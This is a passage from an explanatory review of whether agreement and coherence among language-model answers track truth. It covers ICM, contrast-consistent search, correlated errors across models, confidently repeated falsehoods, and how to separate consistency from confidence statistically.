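Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability, and that the rules mainly keep the search from giving every example the same label. Without the rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with identical labels. They also compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, and ICM's were always better examples for the model. They attribute this to the labels matching the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors also fit that understanding, which makes the labels easier for the model to learn from but no closer to the truth.

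The TruthfulQA result may also be too high. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for this dataset relied on the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were actually true or both were actually false. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government. The candidates London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the model must accept all four or reject all four. A model that is sure London is wrong will then also reject the other three, even if it would have mislabeled them individually. Accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, so this leak can't explain the whole gain.

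Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A user without correct labels to check against wouldn't have known when to stop the search.

Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. They trained a model to give answers with a high joint probability and added a bonus for variety so that it wouldn't give the same answer every time. Average accuracy on 13 language tasks rose from 60.1% to 83.1%, compared with 90.1% for training on correct labels. A bootstrapping version, which needs no training, reached 79.3%.

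Many of these gains also seem to come from understanding the task better. The largest gain was in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.4%. The model started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had probably misunderstood the labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, bootstrapping raised Llama's accuracy only from 65.0% to 66.7%. On a harder version of the exam, Llama improved by nine percentage points, but a model specialised in mathematics got slightly worse.

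### From joint probability to the Shogenji ratio

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. A language model can calculate it by taking the answers in turn:

coherence = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

In theory the order makes no difference, though in practice a model's probabilities depend somewhat on the order of the text in its prompt. Mutual predictability differs in that each answer's probability depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. For two answers, A and B, with Shogenji ratio S, the two scores are:

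coherence = log P(A) + log P(B) + log S

mutual predictability = log P(A | B) + log P(B | A) = log P(A) + log P(B) + 2 log S

Both scores therefore include individual strength, but mutual predictability gives twice as much weight to the relation between the answers as the other score does. The table shows both scores for the sauces, using base-2 logarithms.

| Score | Mayonnaise with both | Mustard and ketchup |
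|---|---|---|
| Individual strength, log P(A) + log P(B) | −3.47 | −3.03 |
| Coherence (Qiu and colleagues) | −1.74 | −2.51 |
| Mutual predictability (ICM) | 0 | −2.00 |
| log S alone | 1.74 | 0.51 |

Only individual strength favours mustard and ketchup. With more than two answers, mutual predictability no longer reduces to these two quantities, but it still depends on both individual strength and the relations between answers. A gain from maximising either coherence or mutual predictability therefore doesn't isolate what those relations contribute.

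### What the theory guarantees

Qiu and colleagues try to explain why choosing coherent answers should make them more accurate. Their main results concern a method that has correct labels for N of the questions. It chooses the set of answers that does best on those questions after subtracting a penalty for low coherence. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most:

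√[(−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labelled questions and a δ of 0.05, a set of answers with a coherence of −20 can differ by about 15 percentage points, and one with a coherence of −100 by about 32. Highly coherent sets are much rarer than incoherent ones, so a coherent set is less likely to match the labelled answers by luck.

In Theorem 5.5, Qiu and colleagues prove that a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the probabilities used to measure coherence are as close as possible to the distribution that generates the true answers. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the answers using those probabilities instead of the true distribution. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available.

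Qiu and colleagues limit this claim. A method with the highest guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily the most accurate, because the minimum may be far below what any method usually achieves. The proof also requires a very small δ, so it covers only unusually bad outcomes. They did not compare their penalty directly with others. For ICM, which uses no labelled questions, they offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, that maximising coherence alone would give similar results.

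The argument for pretrained models also depends on the topic. A model trained on human writing learns what people tend to write, which is a good guide to the truth only where people usually get things right.

### A trial on maths problems

Qiu and colleagues tested the approach on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 questions in each run. In each round of the most successful version, the prompt contained a quarter of the questions with the model's current answers, and the model answered the rest again. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 held-out questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

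The best round of each run averaged 45.9% accuracy, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. The best of many rounds will also score above average by chance. If accuracy varied independently around 36% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about what random error on 100 questions would produce, the best of 40 rounds would average about 46%.

Early trials pushed harder for coherence by making every new answer depend on the other current answers, and the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of responses. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these responses were coherent but poor. They reduced the problem by drawing each new answer from the initial prompt half the time. As with ICM, part of the gain may come from a better grasp of the task, because the model's developer reports 44.4% accuracy with different prompting, well above the trial's starting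 accuracy of 24.9%.

### Subtracting individual strength

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a score that removes individual strength. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the coherence of a set of answers minus the sum of their individual log probabilities:

PMI = log P(a₁, …, aₙ) − [log P(a₁) + … + log P(aₙ)]

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the numbers inside them, so PMI is the logarithm of the Shogenji ratio, which is the joint probability divided by the product of the individual probabilities.

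GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a collection of difficult maths questions. It answered some groups honestly and, as instructed, wrote "incorrect but convincing" solutions to others. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, too weak to follow the mathematics, then scored the text of the solutions. Taken one at a time, the deliberately wrong solutions had higher log probabilities than the honest ones, so choosing by individual log probability would favour the wrong solutions. But the wrong solutions had lower PMI, meaning that they did less to make one another predictable.

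Qiu and colleagues conclude that coherence provides information that individual probability does not. Their experiment comes closer than ICM to testing this, but it subtracts individual strength from a score rather than comparing solutions of equal strength. Suppose that seeing related solutions always reduces the bits needed to encode a text by 10%, whether or not the text is correct. If a group of honest solutions takes 1,100 bits and a group of wrong ones takes 1,000, their PMIs are 110 and 100. The honest group then has the higher PMI, even though PMI provides no information beyond the individual probabilities. Ruling this out would require comparing groups with the same individual log probability.

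Length can have the same effect, because longer texts take more bits to encode and so can have higher PMI. Qiu and colleagues plot both scores against length, which lets readers compare solutions of similar length but doesn't hold their probability fixed. Style is another possible explanation, because the probabilities are for a solution's text rather than its correctness. Honest solutions to related problems may share notation and standard methods, which would make their wording easier to predict even if the judge couldn't distinguish sound reasoning from unsound.

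The errors were also unusual because GPT-5 made them on request. If it invented a separate mistake for each problem, there was little reason to expect the mistakes to agree with one another, any more than the stories of Olsson's random witnesses would. A model with a real misconception might make the same mistake in every solution, and those solutions could predict one another very well. Qiu and colleagues describe all their experiments as preliminary.

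*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to free-text answers and compares whole models instead of single answers. Models whose answers were more predictable from one another tended to have higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The post reports that length, style and the choice of questions do not explain the correlation. However, LMArena measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. The same project also trained models for consistency or other qualities, but none became more accurate at forecasting events, a task they hadn't been trained on.

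### Other features can be as consistent as truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an earlier attempt to find truth through consistency alone. It trains the unlabelled probe described above. Researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to a question about a claim and record the model's activations for each version. They subtract each word's average activation so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. Training then pushes the probe's outputs for the two versions to sum to 1, with one of them close to 0.

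The loss, which training minimises, is zero whenever a probe gives 1 to either a claim or its negation and 0 to the other. Suppose most people believe that an engineer grew up in Glasgow, but he grew up in Edinburgh. A probe that detects truth gives 0 to the claim about Glasgow and 1 to its negation, while a probe that detects popular opinion does the reverse. Both have a loss of zero, so training doesn't favour the one that detects truth. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein raise this objection to treating consistency as a sign that a probe has found truth.

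Ten claims and their negations have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, assignments of ones and zeros with zero loss. A probe can produce only some of them, because it is a simple function of the model's activations. Which one it finds depends on the features that stand out most in those activations. In 2023 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS could pick up the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt instead of the correct answer.

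Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability solves this problem. It does rule out arbitrary labels, since a model couldn't predict one from the others. ICM also did better than CCS in their tests, with 77% against 67% on maths, 91% against 63% on TruthfulQA and 68% against 53% on Alpaca. But labels that follow popular opinion would be as mutually predictable as true ones, because a model that sees a long list of claims labelled by what most people think can predict the next label very well.

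The ICM paper's own experiment with poems shows how much the method depends on the model's existing tendencies. The experiment used pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than chance at choosing it. The rule behind the labels was simple, but the request for the better poem gave no hint of it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out to the model more than truth. They used CCS and several other methods, including bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered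 accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two, perhaps because these features stand out less.

Another test used statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods' scores for political opinions, which have no correct label, were also about as confident as their scores for maths solutions.

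Laurito and colleagues proposed sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, to remove prominent features that have nothing to do with truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests, and it didn't change the overall results. They also added a second training goal to CCS, using correct labels from an easy task about which of two numbers is larger. Separately, they combined many probes in case one of them tracked truth. Some combinations helped, but for the political statements, only combinations of probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. No method worked reliably across all the tests, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

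## When does a model agree with itself on something false?

Labels that follow popular opinion can fit together as well as true ones do. Coherentism has long faced a similar problem. In 1934 the philosopher Moritz Schlick objected that anyone who treats coherence as the test of truth must accept a fairy tale as readily as a historical report, as long as the tale contains no contradictions.

BonJour replied in his 1985 book that justified beliefs must also draw on information from the world. People constantly form beliefs by looking and listening, without choosing or inferring them. Someone who believed a novel would soon see things that conflicted with it, so false beliefs are unlikely to stay coherent for long unless the believer ignores what they observe.

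When a language model answers from memory, its evidence comes from its training text, some of which was written by people who had seen what they described. Sampling the model fifty times, or asking it ten related questions, adds no new observations, because every answer comes from the same weights (the numbers that training sets). If the training text repeats a false story about an engineer's childhood, the model's answers can all repeat it and be perfectly consistent with each other. A search result in the prompt does add new information, but answers that rely on the same document will also share its mistakes.

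### How much correlated reports are worth

The witness model required independence, but reports can be independent to different degrees. Each report scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation, r, is the correlation between two reports' scores over many questions. It is 0 if the reports' errors are unrelated, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

If each of n reports is wrong at a rate of e, the variance of their average error is:

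e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent reports, the variance is e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula this way, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 1.66, and the limit for any number of reports is 1/r, or about 1.67.

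The formula describes how much an average varies, not how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives the variance of the average error directly only if every report has the same error variance. Suppose ten reports on yes-or-no questions are each right 80% of the time. On 60% of the questions all ten repeat a single judgement, and on the rest they are independent, so the error correlation is 0.6. All ten are right 52% of the time and all ten are wrong 12% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 81% of the time, barely more often than a single report. Two independent reports that agreed would be right 94% of the time.

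### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding's audit, published in July 2026, measured how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on 394 questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, and AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Ding measured the rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA. The second row comes from the runs that compared GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1.

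| Model | Average agreement | Majority right | Correlation with correctness | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Its overall error rate was 52%, so strong agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% when fewer than 80% agreed.

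Agreement was a better guide on AIME, with correlations of 0.31 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.47 and 0.59 for the smaller models. This may be because wrong answers can be spread across about a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but the audit did not test this. Because the runners wrote their own prompts and didn't record model versions, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and one fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82), and each model's majority answer was correct 48% of the time. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

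Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples agreed cut the number of samples by 60% and left the majority answer's error rate unchanged. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well, giving an accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 40% for using mini on every question.

### Did confidence do any better?

Ding also compared agreement with two measures of confidence, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Averaging the rankings gave 0.30, no better than agreement alone. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions. On AIME, it could read one for only three questions, and P(True) had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness.

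This comparison is too small to show whether agreement adds anything at a fixed level of confidence, but it suggests that none of these measures would have given much warning of the model's errors on hard questions.

Some of the agreement on GPQA was about an answer's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each order. Majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though mini's uncertainty ranges overlap. The majority chose the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Drawing more samples with the options in a fixed order can't reveal this bias.

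Many of the errors recurred when someone else ran the test. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every runner found at least 80% agreement even though no more than 30% of the samples were right. At least one runner found this for 50% of the questions. Only two or three runners tested a typical question, so "every runner" is a weaker condition than it sounds. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or had an answer key that seemed wrong.

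A smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models had similar results. Ding drew ten samples per question from each of three models on 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, had an average agreement of 0.94, but its majority answer was correct 58% of the time, slightly below the 63% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time for Opus and 20% for Sonnet. Ding calls this check exploratory because it used few samples and didn't control temperature.

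The 48% figure shows that answers can agree strongly and still often be wrong. It isn't an estimate for the models of late 2026, because the GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and OpenAI did not train them to reason at length before answering.

### Errors that different models share

A second model's opinion is not fully independent of the first's, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

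Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict even if they reached them separately, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer will also be counted as sharing an error.

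Ding used a stricter comparison that allowed for each model's preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, about twice the number expected by chance. The result was similar for Sonnet, at ten out of 14, but for Opus it was six out of 12, which could be chance.

Later studies measured the effect of these shared errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

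*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. Each model judged which response in a pair was better, and the table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
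| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models and all six others | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how many of the small models got each pair wrong. This rules out difficulty that also affects small models as the explanation, but other kinds of difficulty could still produce the correlation.

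The same three models gave the most accurate vote despite having the lowest effective number. Adding weaker judges made errors more independent but also more common. The effective number therefore measures how much agreement adds to a single judge's verdict, but it doesn't measure how reliable the combined verdict is.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often outvoted the right one.

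Models appear to share fewer of their errors when they write their own answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its answer at temperature 0. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This standard is stricter than Kim's, which required each model to give the wrong answer only once. Questions without fixed options also allow many more wrong answers.

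### Falsehoods held with high certainty

Tan and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that were the same in every sample. When a larger model was wrong, its samples were therefore more likely to all agree.

They then tested whether several scores could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

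| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because samples that all agree have an entropy of about zero. Its performance can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples and look less certain than these errors. Token probability and P(True) also became much less useful, even though they don't depend on repeated samples. So errors with perfect agreement tend to be confident by other measures too, as we would expect if agreement and confidence mostly reflect the same distribution.

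The last row shows the benefit of a second model. The second model's probe was applied to the first model's answer, so it could use what a different set of weights had learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, even a second model with three billion parameters helped a little.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even though it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model had answered correctly at temperature 0 and in five further samples. They then changed the introduction to the question, for example to a child asking for help with a school project or two students preparing for a test. With these new introductions, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer.

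Simhi and colleagues measured a model's certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the threshold for between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers above a fixed probability was often higher in models further trained to follow instructions. About 20% of the wrong answers from one Mistral model had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of those from the version trained to follow instructions were above 0.9.

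For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%, so these errors were not just random noise. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range for the share of confident errors, from 9% to 43%, across several models and measures of certainty.

In these cases, the model could agree with itself on the right answer under one introduction and on a wrong answer under another. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out falsehoods that a model gives under every introduction, so their figure of 10% to 40% is not the share of all false answers that a model gives confidently. They also tested only models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

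### What newer models show

Evidence on the newest models mostly concerns stated confidence, and the results depend heavily on the model and the task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and give a confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.4% of its answers, compared with 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are shares of all answers, so they don't show how often a confident answer is wrong. The task was so hard that Opus was right only 17% of the time and had an average confidence of 15%, and a model that is seldom confident can't make many confident errors.

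Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave 87 unsolved geometry problems to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model greatly overestimated its chances of solving them, although it tended to give higher chances to the ones it went on to solve. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models usually gave more accurate confidence estimates than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the Gemini 2.5 models.

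None of these results shows how often the newest models repeat the same false answer. The closest evidence is Potash's test, in which GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and composed probabilities were much closer to each other than to the truth.

### Consistency without commitment

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models a set of premises and asked two questions: whether a conclusion followed from them, and whether its negation did. If p and p′ are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, then:

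commitment = p + p′

contradiction = max(0, p + p′ − 1)

Consistent premises can't imply both a conclusion and its negation, so a model contradicts itself if the probabilities it gives to "yes" for the two add up to more than 1. Any total of 1 or less gets a perfect contradiction score, so a model can get one without giving a useful answer, for example by giving "yes" a probability of 0.05 in both cases, for a total of 0.1.

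The table shows results for 204 logic problems. In the last column, a problem counts as decided if one "yes" had a probability of at least 0.6 and was at least 0.1 above the other "yes".

| Model | Average commitment | Average contradiction | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% |

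Qwen2.5-3B is easily the best model if judged only by how rarely it contradicts itself, but it decided only about 15 problems. Declining to decide is correct for the 62 problems whose premises don't settle the answer. The other 142 have a definite answer, and Qwen2.5-3B must have missed at least 127 of them.

Mohammad and Hasan report that it was right on 80% of the problems it decided. But their breakdown by correct answer implies about seven right out of 12, so the accuracy figures are doubtful. The link between low commitment and low contradiction follows from the two definitions, so it doesn't depend on these figures.

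A model that affirms neither of two statements may or may not count as consistent, depending on how the evaluator asks about them. In Li and colleagues' test, answering "no" to both questions was a contradiction because one of the statements had to be true.

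## How should an evaluator separate consistency from confidence?

A model's consistent answers tend to be its confident ones, so an evaluator who finds that consistent answers are right more often still has to work out why. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half with high confidence and half with low. Of the high-confidence answers, 90% are right and 80% are consistent with the model's other answers. Of the low-confidence answers, 50% are right and 20% are consistent. Suppose also that within each half, consistent answers are right as often as inconsistent ones.

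| | Consistent answers that are right | Inconsistent answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Low confidence | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All answers | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

The 24-percentage-point difference in the last row arises only because most consistent answers come from the high-confidence half. Comparing answers within each half (stratifying) removes the difference.

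### When the confidence measure is noisy

Stratifying works here because the evaluator knows which half each answer belongs to. Suppose instead that the confidence measure misclassifies a random 20% of each half. Among answers labeled high-confidence, 88% of the consistent ones and 70% of the inconsistent ones are right. Among those labeled low-confidence, the figures are 70% and 52%. A gap of about 18 points remains in both groups, although consistency still adds nothing for anyone who knows the true confidence.

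The gap remains because consistency helps identify mislabelled answers. Of the answers labelled low-confidence, 50% of the consistent ones really belong in the high-confidence half, compared with 6% of the inconsistent ones.

The usual measures of incremental value have the same problem. The table shows them for this example. The log score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

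| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy confidence | 0.643 | 0.196 | 0.576 |
| Noisy confidence and consistency | 0.689 | 0.189 | 0.558 |
| True confidence | 0.738 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| True confidence and consistency | 0.738 | 0.170 | 0.509 |

Adding consistency to noisy confidence raises the AUROC by 0.046, more than twice the average gain from Gabriel and Wang's combined predictor. So unless the evaluator has measured confidence well, a gain of that size doesn't prove that consistency adds anything.

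Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Swimming-pool deaths rise on days when more ice cream is sold, because both depend on the heat. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales falsely appeared to improve predictions of deaths beyond what the heat ratings provided 92% of the time.

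The severity of the problem depends on the measure's repeatability (statisticians usually call it reliability), which is the correlation between two readings with independent errors. The heat ratings had a repeatability of 0.4. False findings are typically most common when repeatability is between 0.3 and 0.7, and larger samples make them more common because false effects, like real ones, become easier to detect. For one case with 3,000 observations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 48% at a repeatability of 0.4 and 16% at 0.8.

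The same error can make one signal look like two. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It measured how concentrated a model's answers were within one run and across 20 runs. With both measures in a regression, a 0.1 increase in concentration raised the odds of a correct answer by 16% for the within-run measure and 27% for the across-run measure, and both effects were statistically significant. But two noisy measures of the same thing would also tend to both be significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, this happens more than 65% of the time with only 300 observations, even though each measure has a repeatability of 0.8.

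### Checking whether noise could explain the result

An evaluator can calculate how noisy the confidence measure would have to be to explain the whole effect. If consistency adds nothing, its correlation with correctness equals its correlation with true confidence multiplied by the correlation between true confidence and correctness. Random error shrinks each of the two correlations that involve confidence by the square root of the repeatability. The effect of consistency therefore disappears if the repeatability is:

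break-even repeatability = r(consistency, confidence) × r(confidence, correctness) / r(consistency, correctness)

In the example with noisy labels, the three correlations are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.26, so the break-even value is 0.36. Two sets of labels with independent errors would also correlate at 0.36, so label noise accounts for the entire effect. If they had correlated at 0.8, label noise could not have explained the effect.

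This check detects only random error. If a model is always overconfident about engineers, asking it twice will give the same inflated number both times, and the measure will look more accurate than it is.

Using several measures of confidence also helps. Adding a second label that is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces the average gap between consistent and inconsistent answers from 18 points to 13, and adding a third reduces it to 10. The gap would shrink more slowly if the measures shared errors, as real ones often do. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate an underlying quantity from several imperfect measures. If only one measure is available, they suggest repeating the analysis under a range of assumed values for its repeatability.

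### Which confidence should the evaluator hold fixed?

Controlling for one measure of confidence can leave nearly all the variation in another. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale. The average log probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence, and six summaries of the token probabilities together explained 10%. Yet token probability and stated confidence both predicted correctness, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71 respectively.

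Matching answers on token probability alone would therefore leave most of the variation in stated confidence uncontrolled. Consistency could then appear to add information that the model's stated percentage would already have provided.

Kumaran and colleagues also found where the stated confidence comes from. Altering the model's activations at the line break just after the answer changed the stated confidence, but similar changes just before the answer, at the position that produces its first token, had no effect. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer separately after writing it, so the stated confidence is more than a report of token probabilities.

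Stated confidence was only moderately repeatable. Ratings correlated at 0.63 between a run in which the model produced the answer and a run in which the prompt supplied it. That is within the range where Westfall and Yarkoni found false effects most common.

In some tasks, a model's stated confidence barely varies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 percentage points, so almost any two of its answers would count as matched on confidence, even if their chances of being right were very different. For three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, higher confidence went with more errors. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the models, so confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.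 Evaluators therefore need to match answers from the same model.

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can calculate first-token confidence in two ways. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 30%, the other letters 10% in total, and words that would begin a sentence 60%. Its confidence in B is 30% as a raw probability but 75% as a share of the probability given to letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both and points out that neither is the probability of the final answer when a model reasons before choosing.

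### Comparisons across datasets and within a question

The link between probability and correctness also changes with the task. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the log probabilities of whole outputs with their correctness on six benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, more probable outputs were much more likely to be right. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the relationship was negative for models that had only been pretrained and mostly positive for models that had been trained further.

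The same log probability can therefore be evidence for correctness on one dataset and against it on another. An evaluator who fitted one calibration curve to both would adjust for confidence wrongly on each, and consistency could appear to add information because it indicates which dataset an answer came from. Outputs drawn with different sampling settings also shouldn't share a curve, because Zenn and Geiping found that changing the settings usually made outputs more probable but didn't reliably improve correctness.

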